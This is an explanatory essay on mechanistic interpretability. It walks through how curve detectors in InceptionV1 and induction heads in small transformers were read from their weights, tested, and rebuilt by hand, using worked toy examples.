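Tolerance of different radii may start in the third layer, where some neurons prefer several nested curves at the same angle. The group believed that these neurons help the later detectors accept both tight and gentle curves. Information about colour reaches the curve detectors through the line detectors. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes how colour-contrast neurons connect to the line detectors. A change of colour across a line excites the line detector, and a change along the line inhibits it. This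 holds for all hues, so any colour contrast can serve as evidence of a boundary. These connections would also help explain why feature visualizations of the curve detectors have contrasting colours on the two sides of the curve.

### An invented example

The two grids below are invented to show the arithmetic, and a real detector has many more inputs. The grids connect two early curve detectors to a full detector that prefers an arch. One early detector prefers small arches, and the other prefers small bowls, or upside-down arches.

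```
From the small-arch detector      From the small-bowl detector

 -1    3    4    3   -1             0   -2   -3   -2    0
  3    0   -1    0    3            -2    0    0    0   -2
  2   -1   -1   -1    2            -1    0    0    0   -1
  0    0    0    0    0             0    0    0    0    0
  0    0    0    0    0             0    0    0    0    0
```

Suppose an arch fills the window, and the small-arch detector has an activation of 2 at the three middle positions of the top row and 1 at the four positions down the sides. Multiplying by the weights gives 2 × (3 + 4 + 3) + 1 × (3 + 3 + 2 + 2) = 30. To imitate the echoes in 3a, suppose the small-bowl detector also responds weakly to the arch, with an activation of 1 at the same three top positions. This contributes −7. Adding a constant of −5 gives a total of 18.

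If we replace the arch with a bowl whose lowest point touches the top row, the two early detectors swap roles at those three positions. For a straight horizontal line along the top row, we assume both detectors have an activation of 1 all the way across.

| Image | From small arches | From small bowls | Constant | Total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arch | 30 | −7 | −5 | 18 | 18 |
| Straight line | 8 | −7 | −5 | −4 | 0 |
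| Bowl | 10 | −14 | −5 | −9 | 0 |

The totals are in the same order as the group's recordings from 3b:379 on photographs. Without the second grid, the output would be 5 for the bowl and 3 for the line. Inhibition from the opposite orientation is therefore a likely reason the echoes in 3a have disappeared by 3b.

### Where the curve detectors' output goes

A neuron's outgoing weights also give a separate check on what it detects. If 3b:379 detected clocks, one would expect later neurons to use it as evidence of clocks. *Zoom In* reports that the neurons that rely on the curve detectors mostly detect things that naturally involve curves, such as circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature.

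A circle detector in layer 4a combines curve detectors of all orientations, each at the position where its piece of the circle should be. Another kind of neuron, called an evolute detector, combines the same curves facing away from the middle. Olah and colleagues found the same arrangement at smaller sizes earlier in the network, where tiny curves in the third layer build small circles in 3a. This recurrence makes it less likely that the researchers overinterpreted a coincidence in one set of weights.

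### One pattern at ten orientations

Even with good names, thousands of weights per neuron are too many to explain individually. The circuit can still be explained because its weights repeat. Flipping every grid of weights in the arch detector upside down and replacing every input with its upside-down counterpart gives nearly the same weights as the bowl detector's.

The group called this equivariance, borrowing a term from the mathematics of symmetry. A function f is equivariant if transforming its input has the same effect as transforming its output:

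f(g · x) = g · f(x)

For the curve detectors, x is an image patch and f(x) is the list of ten responses. On the left side of the equation, g rotates the patch by a tenth of a turn, and on the right it moves each response one place along the list, so each neuron takes the value its neighbour had.

The corresponding statement about weights is

W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b))

where T replaces a neuron with its rotated counterpart, and the grid of weights rotates too. A convolutional network satisfies a rule like this exactly, by design, for shifts in position. Nobody built in the version for rotation. Training produced it, and it holds only approximately.

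Olah and colleagues illustrate the pattern with four early and four late curve detectors, spaced 90 degrees apart. The 16 grids of weights between them are easier to understand when arranged by the angle between the two neurons. Each early detector excites the late detector at the same angle and inhibits the one at the opposite angle. A reader who understands the grids for one late detector can predict the others by rotating them. They compare this to decompiling a program and noticing that the compiler pasted the same function into many places.

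The Alignment Newsletter puts the curve circuit at around 50,000 parameters and says that equivariance reduces the amount to understand by about 50 times, which would leave roughly 1,000 numbers. Ten rotated copies would account for only a factor of ten, so the estimate presumably also includes symmetries among the earlier neurons. It is a rough measure of how much remains to be explained, not a count of weights that anyone has checked.

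The saving also depends on how closely the copies match. The formula with ten equal steps describes a family spaced every 36 degrees, but the real family has two large gaps in its coverage. Olah and colleagues chose their four detectors for their clean weights and even spacing. They warned that a member of a family may be wired slightly differently from the rest or have a small exception, which someone who studied only one copy would miss.

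They also predicted that if these families are useful for the task, a network forced to have rotated copies of its neurons would learn the same ones. To test this, they trained a network loosely modelled on InceptionV1, in which half the neurons came in sets of 16 rotations and the other half were forced to be invariant to rotation. Its accuracy was "abysmal", in their word, because they had made no effort to tune it. But the layer corresponding to 3b learned curve detectors, along with several other families they had identified in InceptionV1. This is decent evidence that the curve family is more than a convenient grouping, but weaker evidence that its ten sets of weights in InceptionV1 really match.

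Finding the families originally took a lot of work because someone had to look through the neurons for ones that resembled each other. Gorton later automated the search by comparing features under every rotation and reflection and keeping the best match. Shah wondered whether equivariance is common in networks trained on realistic tasks or specific to vision, and what it would look like in natural language.

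### Combing

Combing, the algorithm's extra response to short lines at right angles to the curve, still has no agreed explanation. Of the group's hypotheses, only the one that attributes combing to a shortcut in building the detector concerns the weights.

A curve detector should respond to a distinct curve and not to a texture of many parallel lines. One way to do this is to have parallel lines beside the curve inhibit the detector directly, and the network has some weak inhibition of this kind. But the inhibition from many parallel lines could add up to a very large negative number and outweigh the response to a real curve.

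The network could also inhibit a curve detector indirectly, which would limit the inhibition. Lines inhibit second-layer edge detectors that are perpendicular to them. If a curve detector gets some excitation from edge detectors perpendicular to its curve, lines parallel to the curve would silence those edge detectors and remove that excitation. Because an edge detector's output cannot fall below zero, the curve detector can lose only the excitation it was getting from them. This mechanism needs no extra neurons, but it would have a visible side effect: lines perpendicular to the curve would excite the curve detector.

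The group offered this explanation only as a possibility. They had found some third-layer neurons that respond to a line with several other lines sticking out of it, and thought these neurons contributed to combing. That would explain how the network produces combing, but not why training led to it. Combing also occurs in line detectors and in networks trained to recognize places instead of objects, so an explanation specific to ImageNet's clocks is probably too narrow.

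### How far the weights can be trusted

A neuron's weights cover all of its incoming connections, so any second function would have to show up somewhere in them. Testing the neuron with images can't rule out a second function, because there could always be an untested image that excites it for a different reason. *Zoom In* reports no sign of a second function in the curve detectors' weights, but adds that the researchers did not understand the role of many smaller weights.

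The small weights are a substantial exception. *Visualizing Weights* describes a long tail of them that becomes impractical to examine, and says nobody knows how much they matter. A single small weight can't do much, but thousands can add up, particularly if the neurons behind them tend to be active together. Researchers who look only at the largest weights are also more likely to find the main function they already expected. As a more direct check, the group set the weights of a similar circuit by hand and tested whether it detected curves.

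The neuron names are a weaker part of the account. "Early curves along the tangent excite the curve detector" explains curve detection only if the early curve detectors do detect curves, and the evidence for that comes mostly from feature visualizations and example images. Reading the early detectors' weights requires names for the neurons before them, and so on down to the first layer. The researchers spent months on the ten neurons in 3b but only a few minutes on many of the others in the first five layers, and they described some of their families as categories of convenience.

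Some neurons were never named. One of these, neuron 44 in the second layer, looked thoroughly polysemantic. Gorton applied a sparse autoencoder to that layer and found that the neuron contributes to several features, including brightness gradients at various angles, colour contrast, and the kind of edges that later layers assemble into lines. A circuit diagram made only of named neurons could omit such a contribution, even though it carries the information the diagram is about.

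Skipping the intermediate neurons can also cause errors. *Visualizing Weights* gives an example from the boundary detectors in 3b, which respond where fine texture meets coarse texture, whichever side the fine texture is on. A fine-texture neuron two layers earlier excites the boundary detector in some images and inhibits it in others. Multiplying the weights together cancels the two effects, which makes the earlier neuron's influence look close to zero when it is actually strong. The grids for the curve detectors also skip a cut-off at zero, but their clear curve shapes suggest that the main pattern survives.

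Weights describe every connection the network could use, but they don't show which ones matter for a given input. A large weight from an inactive neuron contributes nothing. *Circuit Insights* (2025) compares a feature's connections in the weights with those that contribute on a specific input, using a language-model feature that becomes active on variants of the word "all". Two of the feature's strongest connections according to the weights also appeared in the trace for the phrase "The team completed all", along with others that depended on the earlier words. This matters less for a curve detector, since the same few families of neurons contribute most to its activation whenever a curve is present, but it limits what anyone can learn about a whole network from its weights alone.

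Later researchers have mostly kept the idea of a circuit but built it from different parts. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) builds circuits for transformers that classify images, using estimates of how strongly each part affects the output on actual images. In one model, circuits made of sparse autoencoder features scored 94.1% on a measure of how well a circuit alone reproduces the model's score for a category, while circuits made of neurons by the same procedure scored 61.4%. Neurons in these transformers are more polysemantic than those in convolutional networks, so the gap for InceptionV1 could well be smaller. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) returns to reading weights that are the same for every image. It uses them to recover a graph of connected concepts in a vision transformer, with learned features in place of the curve circuit's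 neurons.

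## The induction algorithm read from the weights

The curve circuit is readable partly because its weights form small pictures in which a person can see the outline of a curve. An attention head's weights form no such pictures. They are stored in four matrices, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O. In most of the small models that Elhage and colleagues trained, these matrices convert between the 768 numbers of the residual stream and 64 numbers inside the head. None of those numbers means anything by itself, so the researchers multiplied matrices together until the rows and columns of the product both corresponded to tokens, which people can read.

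### Two calculations in one head

For each position i, a head multiplies the residual stream by W_Q to get a query. For each position j it multiplies by W_K to get a key. To score position j from position i, it multiplies the query and the key entry by entry and adds up the results:

score(i, j) = (W_Q x_i)ᵀ (W_K x_j) = x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j

A function called softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, counting only position i and the positions before it. The head then moves information in proportion to those shares. Elhage and colleagues write the whole process in two lines:

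A = softmax(xᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x)

h(x) = (A ⊗ W_O W_V) · x

Here x is the residual stream, with one vector per position, and h(x) is what the head adds to it. A is the matrix of attention shares, with a row for each position that attends and a column for each position it can attend to. The tensor product ⊗ means that A and W_O W_V act on different sides of x. A mixes vectors from different positions, while W_O W_V applies the same transformation to the vector at every position.

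In this form the four matrices appear only in pairs. Doubling every entry of W_Q and halving every entry of W_K would change all the queries and keys but leave the scores the same. The query and the key are therefore just intermediate results, and interpretation should focus on the product W_Qᵀ W_K, or W_QK for short. The same goes for W_O W_V, or W_OV. Using the multiplied-out matrices gives identical output, but no one would run a model this way because they are far slower to compute with.

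To reach tokens at both ends, one more step is needed on each side. The embedding matrix W_E turns a token into its starting vector, and the unembedding matrix W_U turns a final vector into logits. For a head in the first layer this gives two large tables:

- **The QK circuit**, W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E, contains the score that each possible present token gives to each possible earlier token.
- **The OV circuit**, W_U W_OV W_E, contains the amount by which attending to each possible token raises or lowers the logit of each possible next token.

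The current token affects where the head attends, but not what the head does with the token it finds. Suppose a single head raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". In both cases it attends to "keep", and the OV circuit then raises the probability of both "mind" and "bay", whichever preposition came last. The head must therefore also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues found many errors of this kind in their one-layer models, which would be baffling to someone who saw only the model's output.

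The separation also allows heads that attend in the same way to have opposite effects. Neel Nanda, a core contributor to the *Framework* paper, lists "anti-induction heads" in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*. These attend where an induction head would, but lower the probability of the token they attend to. Nanda didn't know why models have them.

### Why one layer is not enough

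Square brackets distinguish the token [A] from the attention table A. In the text [A][B][C][A], an induction head at the last position should attend to [B], because [B] came right after the earlier [A].

A first-layer head can't do this, whatever its weights. The vector at each position encodes only the token there, and the head may also use the positions, so the score that the last [A] gives to [B] depends only on those two tokens and their positions. If the first [A] is replaced with a [D], so that the text reads [D][B][C][A], there is no longer a reason to attend to [B], but its score stays the same because neither [B] nor the last [A] has changed or moved.

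A one-layer model can imitate induction in some special cases. Tokenizers often store a name with a space before it, such as " Ralph", as one token but split the name into "R" and "alph" when there is no space. Elhage and colleagues found heads that attend from "R" back to an earlier " Ralph" and predict "alph". This works because the attended token contains the continuation, so the head needs no information about neighbouring tokens.

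General induction needs a key that depends on the token before the attended one. In an ordinary transformer, a head in an earlier layer has to supply information about that preceding token. Olsson and colleagues later built the dependence directly into the architecture, and one-layer models with this change showed the improvement in in-context learning that ordinary one-layer models lack.

### Shifting the keys by one position

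Suppose a first-layer head always attends to the position just before. Ignoring the other heads, the vector at position j after that layer is

x_j = e_j + W_OV^prev e_(j−1)

where e_j is the embedding of the token at position j, and W_OV^prev is the previous-token head's OV matrix. The vector now contains the token at that position together with a kind of label saying which token came before it.

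A second-layer head calculates each score by comparing two of these sums. Each sum has two parts, so the score formula expands into four terms.

| Term in the score | What the head compares |
|---|---|
| e_iᵀ W_QK e_j | the present token with the candidate token |
| e_iᵀ W_QK W_OV^prev e_(j−1) | the present token with the token before the candidate |
| (W_OV^prev e_(i−1))ᵀ W_QK e_j | the token before the present one with the candidate token |
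| (W_OV^prev e_(i−1))ᵀ W_QK W_OV^prev e_(j−1) | the two preceding tokens with each other |

Induction uses the comparison in the second row. If the matrix in the middle gives a high score when the two tokens are the same, the head attends to any position whose preceding token matches the present token. Elhage and colleagues write this term as Id ⊗ A^(h−1) ⊗ W. Id (the identity) leaves the query side in place, A^(h−1) moves the key side by one position, and W scores the match. The candidate token itself does not affect this term and matters only when the OV circuit copies it.

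This is an example of K-composition, in which an earlier head's output changes a later head's keys. In Q-composition it changes the queries, and in V-composition it changes the values, the information that the later head moves. Nanda illustrates the three with the phrase "The Eiffel Tower is located in". Q-composition would use "located" to make the query at "in" search for a place. K-composition would use "Eiffel" to mark "Tower" as the end of a name worth attending to. V-composition would take the fact "is in Paris", which the model has already added at "Tower", and move it to "in".

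Unlike Q- and K-composition, V-composition can be reduced to a single combined head. Moving information by the attention pattern A¹ and then by A² is the same as moving it once by the product A² A¹, so two heads that each look one token back act together like a head that looks two tokens back. Elhage and colleagues call these combinations virtual attention heads. Removing them had little effect on the two-layer model's predictions, so they could focus on how heads affect each other's attention.

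The induction head searches for an earlier appearance of the current token, while the previous-token head only labels each token with the one before it. The previous-token head adds the label to [B] when the model processes [B], before anyone could know that [A] will appear again. *Induction* (Demidov and Goswami, 2024), a teaching summary, mistakenly describes the previous-token head as searching back for an earlier appearance of the current word and recalling what followed it. Anyone who looked only at attention patterns could make a similar mistake, since they would see one head attending one token back and another making all the successful predictions.

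### A worked example

The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a tiny invented model with four tokens: a start token, [A], [B] and [C]. Each is a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1, so [A] is (0, 1, 0, 0) and [B] is (0, 0, 1, 0). The residual stream has eight entries, four for the token at that position and four for the label. If the label shared entries with the token, a [B] that follows an [A] would look partly like an [A].

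The model has to predict the token after start, [A], [B], [C], [A]. The previous-token head labels each position with the token before it. The first position has no earlier token, so there the head attends to the start token itself.

The induction head's query at position 4 is 4 times the vector for [A], which is (0, 4, 0, 0). Its key at each position is that position's label. At position 2 the label is (0, 1, 0, 0), so the score is 4 × 1 = 4. Every other label gives a score of 0.

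| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | start | [A] | [B] | [C] | [A] |
| Label (preceding token) | start | start | [A] | [B] | [C] |
| Score from position 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Attention share | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.932 | 0.017 | 0.017 |

Since e⁴ is about 54.6 and e⁰ is 1, the total is 54.6 + 4 = 58.6. Position 2's share is 54.6 / 58.6, or about 93%, and each of the other four gets 1 / 58.6.

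Suppose the OV circuit raises the logit of each attended token by 5 times its attention weight, except that attention to the start token adds nothing. Then [B] gains 5 × 0.932 = 4.66. [A] appears twice and gains 5 × (0.017 + 0.017) = 0.17, and [C] gains 0.09. If the three tokens were otherwise equally likely, the probability of [B] would rise from 33% to about 98%.

Without the one-position shift from the previous-token head, the same matching rule could only compare the present [A] with the tokens themselves. The head would give 49% of its attention to the first [A] and 49% to the present one, raising the logit of [A] by 4.87 and that of [B] by only 0.04. The model would then predict [A] again instead of continuing the sequence with [B].

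If the text were start, [A], [C], [B], [A], the label on [C] would be [A], and the same weights would predict [C]. The weights do not pair [A] with any particular successor.

Trained heads behave less neatly than the toy model. The first-layer head in Elhage and colleagues' two-layer model attended mainly to the previous token, but also, less strongly, to the present token and the one two back. When the toy model finds no match, it spreads its attention evenly, whereas the trained induction heads attend to the start token, which contributes only a small vector.

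### Does the trained model do this?

So far this is a derivation of how a transformer could do induction. To find out whether their two-layer model did, Elhage and colleagues started by measuring how strongly each second-layer head reads from each first-layer head. For K-composition the score is

‖W_QK² W_OV¹‖ / (‖W_QK²‖ · ‖W_OV¹‖)

The superscripts give the layer. The double bars stand for the Frobenius norm, which measures a matrix's overall size as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The product in the numerator is large when the later head's keys depend on exactly the directions the earlier head writes to, and zero when they do not depend on those directions at all. The Q-composition score uses the transpose of W_QK², and the V-composition score uses W_OV² instead. The researchers then subtracted the value expected for random matrices of the same shape.

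Each attention head reads from and writes to a small subspace of the residual stream, often 64 dimensions out of hundreds, so two heads can easily use mostly separate subspaces. Most pairs did interact little. The original diagram showed one exception, in which several second-layer heads had strong K-composition with the same first-layer head. That first-layer head was the previous-token head, and the second-layer heads were the ones that behaved like induction heads.

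A large score means only that two heads are connected. For induction, the connection has to match identical tokens, and the head's OV circuit has to copy. Each of these behaviors is described by a token-to-token table. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries, too many to check by eye, so Elhage and colleagues summarized the tables with their eigenvalues.

### What a positive eigenvalue indicates

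An eigenvector of a matrix M is a vector v that the matrix only rescales, and the eigenvalue λ is the scale factor:

M v = λ v

For an OV circuit, an eigenvector v is a weighted combination of tokens. If its eigenvalue λ is positive, attending to that combination raises its own logits. The combination might be the different spellings and capitalizations of one word, or it might contrast singular words with plural ones, so that attending to a plural word makes other plurals more likely and singulars less likely. In the worked example, the OV circuit multiplies every token except the start token by 5, so its eigenvalues are 5, 5, 5 and 0. A head that suppressed the tokens it attended to would have negative eigenvalues.

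A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and many that are complex numbers. An overwhelmingly positive set is therefore unlikely to arise by accident. To put this on a scale, the researchers divide the sum of the eigenvalues by the sum of their absolute values:

Σ λ / Σ |λ|

The result is 1 if the eigenvalues are all positive and −1 if they are all negative. Multiplying two matrices in either order gives the same nonzero eigenvalues, so the calculation can use a 64×64 matrix instead of the one with 2.5 billion entries.

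In a one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads were copying heads by this measure, which agreed with what the researchers saw when they inspected the largest entries. In the two-layer model, they calculated the measure twice for each head, once for the OV circuit and once for the K-composition term in the QK circuit. In the K-composition term, positive eigenvalues indicate that tokens get high scores when compared with themselves. Both measures were close to 1 for all the induction heads.

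Still, a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues without copying every token. Here is an invented one for a vocabulary of two tokens, where each column gives the effect of attending to one of them:

| | Attend to P | Attend to Q |
|---|---|---|
| Change in logit of P | −1 | 2 |
| Change in logit of Q | −3 | 4 |

The matrix has eigenvalues 1 and 2, yet attending to P lowers the logit of P. This can happen because the two eigenvectors, (1, 1) and (2, 3), point in nearly the same direction, and the matrix acts quite differently on vectors that point in other directions. The eigenvalues of any matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal, which here is −1 + 4 = 3. In a token-to-token table, the diagonal contains each token's effect on itself, so a positive sum means that tokens promote themselves on average, though some can be exceptions.

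Elhage and colleagues knew this and called the measure strong evidence rather than proof. They also looked at the diagonal entries directly, which were mostly positive, and considered counting how often a token raises its own logit more than any other. These alternatives supported the same conclusion, but the researchers weren't sure that any of them was the right definition of "copying". In somewhat larger models, they had seen heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, rather than a specific token, which helps with pronouns and verbs.

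### The circularity worry

One objection to this test is that the choice of heads may have guaranteed the result. The researchers chose these heads because their K-composition was unusually strong, then tested the theory partly by examining the K-composition term.

They replied that selecting by size doesn't determine sign. A strong connection could just as well have had negative or mixed eigenvalues, and the selection didn't involve the OV circuits, which also turned out positive. This is a good reply because the Frobenius norm squares every entry, so reversing the sign of a whole matrix makes every positive eigenvalue negative but leaves the matrix's score unchanged.

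Later checks also compared the heads' weights with their behaviour, which had played no part in selecting them. In small attention-only models, Olsson and colleagues found that a head's copying score on random tokens correlated well with the eigenvalue measure for its OV circuit, as did its prefix-matching score with the sum of the eigenvalues of the previous-token term. A researcher could therefore predict fairly well from the weights alone how a head would behave on a repeated random sequence.

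Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, reported a replication in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper. Redwood's two-layer models reliably developed previous-token heads in the first layer and induction heads in the second, often one of each. K-composition with the previous-token head dominated the induction head's QK circuit. The previous-token head copied information into a new part of the residual stream, and the induction head's QK matrix translated it back into the form used for ordinary tokens, much as in the toy model, which has separate entries for labels. Redwood also tested the explanation by replacing the learned attention patterns with idealized ones.

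*Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (2024) also supports this account, with evidence from training. In a two-layer transformer trained to copy arbitrary patterns, the directions that one layer writes to and the other reads from aligned abruptly, at the same time as the model began to copy patterns unlike those in its training data.

### The bug in the composition diagram

After publication, Elhage and colleagues discovered that the diagram of composition scores was wrong because of a shortcut in a software library they had written. The order in which two matrices are multiplied doesn't affect the eigenvalues of the product, and the library used this fact to save time. But the same shortcut had also been applied to the Frobenius norm, which can depend on the order. For example, two matrices can multiply to zero in one order and to a nonzero matrix in the other.

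The library had accidentally calculated how much the induction head's query reads from the directions the previous-token head writes to. An induction head needs this overlap to match the current token against the label. The faulty score was therefore high for induction and low for most other kinds of composition.

In the corrected diagram, K-composition with the previous-token head is as important as before. The main addition is that two of the induction heads also rely on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. The original paper had incorrectly said that significant composition in this model involved only one first-layer head.

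The error also makes the circularity worry slightly more serious, because the faulty score was more specific to induction than the researchers had intended. But the score still measured size, so their argument about signs holds. The error does weaken their claim to have accounted for everything in the model. The algorithm with a single previous-token head is the minimal version, and some heads in the model used to illustrate it do something more elaborate.

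Elhage and colleagues had already seen more complicated versions in other two-layer models. Some have an extra first-layer head that attends further back than the previous token, presumably to produce a term of the form A^(h−1) ⊗ A^(h−2) ⊗ W. This term compares the token before the present one with the token two places before the candidate. On the text [A][B][C] … [A][B], it would help the induction head find [C] by matching the earlier [A] as well as [B], which is useful when [B] is a common word with many successors.

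### A different route to the same behaviour

Olsson and colleagues reported evidence that induction heads in GPT-2, an earlier language model from OpenAI, can also use a mechanism other than the key-shifting circuit. This mechanism moves information about positions instead of tokens. They compared it to pointer arithmetic, in which a program stores the address of a piece of data and adds to that address to reach the next piece.

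In the text [A][B][C][A], numbered from 1, the steps are:

1. At the last position, an earlier head attends to the previous copy of the same token, at position 1, and copies that position into the residual stream. Nanda calls this a duplicate-token head.
2. The induction head builds its query from this copied position and moves it forward by one, from 1 to 2.
3. The head attends to position 2, finds [B], and copies it as usual.

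Since the copied position enters through the query, this is Q-composition. Adding one to a position may sound like something a matrix can't do, but models often represent positions with waves. If position n is the pair (sin ωn, cos ωn), where ω sets the wave's frequency, then

sin ω(n + 1) = cos ω · sin ωn + sin ω · cos ωn

cos ω(n + 1) = cos ω · cos ωn − sin ω · sin ωn

The new pair is the old one rotated by the angle ω. The rotation is the same for every n, and a rotation is a matrix multiplication, so the QK circuit can include it.

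The models in the two Anthropic papers could not use this method. They add positional information just before calculating queries and keys, so it affects where a head attends but never enters the residual stream. As a result, no head can copy it from one position to another. GPT-2 does add positional information to the residual stream.

GPT-2 also has the kind of earlier head that the position-based mechanism needs. *Duplicate token neurons in the first layer of GPT-2* identifies three first-layer heads in the smallest version of GPT-2 that put almost all their attention on copies of the current token. In one of them, attention to copies falls off exponentially with distance. These heads make the position-based mechanism more plausible, although they could serve other purposes, and Olsson and colleagues described their own evidence only briefly. In the glossary, Nanda observes that models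 with learned positional embeddings, such as GPT-2, seem to form induction heads less easily. Nanda guesses that the two methods compete during training and that each weakens the push towards the other.

Heads that use key-shifting and heads that rely wholly on copied positions would both pass the test on repeated random tokens. The eigenvalue test for key-shifting would distinguish them, because the second kind does not need a matching previous-token term.

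### Tokens at both ends

Much of the doubt about the curve circuit is about whether its neurons are labelled correctly. The induction account is better supported on this point because the rows and columns of the QK and OV tables in an attention-only transformer are tokens, such as " Ralph", which researchers can identify without feature visualizations or labelled examples.

The tables are much harder to look through than a curve detector's weights. A curve detector has 6,400 weights from layer 3a, arranged in small pictures, while a single OV table has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compared understanding a one-layer model to understanding a large database, whose workings are no mystery but whose contents no one can keep in mind. Individual entries can also mislead. A head may have a weight of zero for some pair of tokens only because another head already does that job. And QK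 scores for different present tokens aren't comparable, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores within one row.

Mathematically the two kinds of weights are closer than they look. A convolution is a sum over fixed offsets, and Elhage and colleagues point out that each offset can be written as an attention pattern that always attends to the same relative position:

W ∗ x = Σ_v A^v ⊗ W_v

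Here v runs over the offsets in the window, and W_v contains the weights for offset v. A perfect previous-token head is one such term, with an offset of one token back. An induction head has no fixed offset. It might attend 3 tokens back in one sentence and 300 in the next, and most of the circuit determines how far back to attend. In the curve circuit, each weight's position in its grid already determines the offset.

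Researchers can do without labels only by leaving out the MLP layers. An MLP neuron applies a nonlinear function to its input, so they can't multiply matrices straight through it. They would have to label these neurons, as they did on InceptionV1. The only ones that Elhage and colleagues found easier to interpret were near the start of a model, where neurons often respond to groups of short phrases with similar meanings. Because many heads also read from the MLP layers, Elhage and colleagues estimated that their method could cover less than a third of a standard transformer's weights. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues still could not reverse-engineer an induction head in a model with MLP layers.

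*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) partly gets around this problem in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. It uses sparse autoencoders to break the residual stream into features, then expands the attention score into a sum over pairs of features, one from the query side and one from the key side. The algebra is the same as in the table of four terms above, with features in place of token embeddings.

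The model completed the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Both steps of the small-model circuit were recognizable. Some heads carried information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally", where it activated a feature for a token that follows "Aunt". Other heads then attended from the second "Aunt" to "Sally" and copied the name.

But the attention had different causes. The previous-token head in the idealized circuit relies on position alone, whereas the heads in Haiku that linked "Sally" to the first "Aunt" did so mainly because features for first names at "Sally" interacted with features for titles, such as "Aunt" and "Mr.", at "Aunt". The later heads attended to names in general and, more specifically, to the names of aunts and uncles. On a similar text about "Aunt Mary Sue", the model used "Mary" to find the token that had followed "Mary"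 earlier, as simple induction would, and also matched features for the names of aunts and uncles at the two positions.

Kamath and colleagues had to say what each feature represents to describe any of this, so the labelling problem of the curve circuit recurs once the MLP layers are included again. Their method also explains the score of one position at a time, but a head's attention depends on how that score compares with all the others. In the induction example they set aside the effect of position, although it should matter when a text mentions more than one aunt.

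## Rebuilding the mechanisms by hand

One way to test a claim to understand a mechanism in a neural network is to build the mechanism without any training and check whether it behaves like the learned one. This can expose an explanation that sounds complete but leaves out whatever makes the network work. For example, a curve detector can be described as adding up small curves that lie along a larger one. Someone building a working version must also decide how much each small curve counts, how much inhibition it takes to stop the detector from responding to a straight line, and what the constant should be.

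Researchers have rebuilt curve detectors by hand far more fully than induction heads. Chris Olah set all the weights of a network that detects curves. With induction heads in a trained model, the closest researchers have come is replacing only the attention patterns of individual heads. Theorists have also worked out weights that perform induction, mainly to prove what a transformer can do.

### The artificial artificial neural network

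The OpenAI group called its hand-built curve detectors an "artificial artificial neural network". The contribution notes to *Curve Circuits* credit Olah with making it and Nick Cammarata with expanding on it for the article. Rohin Shah reported in the Alignment Newsletter that the author set the weights without looking at the original network. Olah and colleagues call this a cleanroom reimplementation, a software term for writing a new version of a program from a description of what it does, without access to the original code.

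The term "clean room" is a little generous here, because in software the people who studied the original are normally kept apart from the people who write the copy, and Olah had already spent a great deal of time with InceptionV1's weights. But nobody remembers tens of thousands of separate numbers, so Olah could have remembered little besides the pattern, which is what the test is about.

The network had hundreds of neurons across five layers, and Olah set its weights with a small Python program. The program's size matters because a patient person could match the circuit's responses by adjusting each of its roughly 50,000 parameters separately, with little understanding of how it works. A short program has far fewer things to adjust, so a match is better evidence of understanding.

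An invented rule shows how a few symbols can fill in thousands of weights. Suppose we want to connect line detectors to a curve detector. For each position (i, j) in the curve detector's window, the weight could be

w(i, j) = e^(−d²) · cos 2(α − τ)

Here d is the distance, in grid cells, from that position to the curve the detector prefers, τ is the direction of the curve's tangent at the nearest point, and α is the angle of the line detector. On the curve itself, a line detector aligned with the tangent gets a weight of 1, one 45 degrees off gets 0, and a perpendicular one gets −1. The weights shrink to 37% of these values one cell away from the curve, and to about 2% two cells away. The same formula works for all ten curve detectors, because changing the preferred orientation only rotates the curve. With 12 line detectors and a 5×5 window, it sets 12 × 10 × 25 = 3,000 weights.

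The invented rule would produce the opposite of combing, because lines at right angles to the curve would lower the response instead of raising it. Anyone who built detectors this way would notice the mismatch as soon as they drew a curve with lines across it.

The group compared the hand-built neurons with InceptionV1's by showing both sets drawn curves. The hand-built neurons approximated the originals across a range of radii and orientations. Olah's 2020 slides present the comparison as an answer to how the researchers know they aren't fooling themselves. In a later talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah described rewriting the whole circuit from scratch as the furthest the group had gone in testing whether these neurons really detect curves.

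Shah, who did not work on the project, called the result a powerful validation that at least one author really understood the curve detectors. That seems right for the detection of drawn curves. Shah also pointed out that 50,000 parameters is still far fewer than the billions in large language models.

### What the drawn curves could not test

Shah notes in the same summary that the hand-built detectors were not robust to colours and textures, whereas *Curve Detectors* reports that the natural ones largely are. Elsewhere in the newsletter, Shah says the purpose of handwriting a circuit is to check that it performs as well as the learned one. By that standard, the rebuild did well on shape but fell short on colour and texture.

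Missing inputs could plausibly explain the shortfall. The usual short description of the algorithm goes only from edges to lines to curves. But the contribution notes to *Curve Circuits* say that Cammarata studied how shape neurons in the early layers gradually take in more sophisticated texture and "cosmetic" neurons, so the learned circuit has inputs that the description omits. A network built without them would probably respond less reliably when colours change. One could test this by adding those inputs to the Python program and checking whether it becomes robust.

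A match on drawn curves also doesn't show whether the two neurons would match on photographs, where the group's labels left 45% of neuron 3b:379's output unexplained. A hand-built neuron could help explain that output because it was designed only to detect curves. If it misfired on the same photographs as 3b:379, the misfires would look like a side effect of detecting curves in this way. If it didn't, something else in 3b:379's weights would be responsible.

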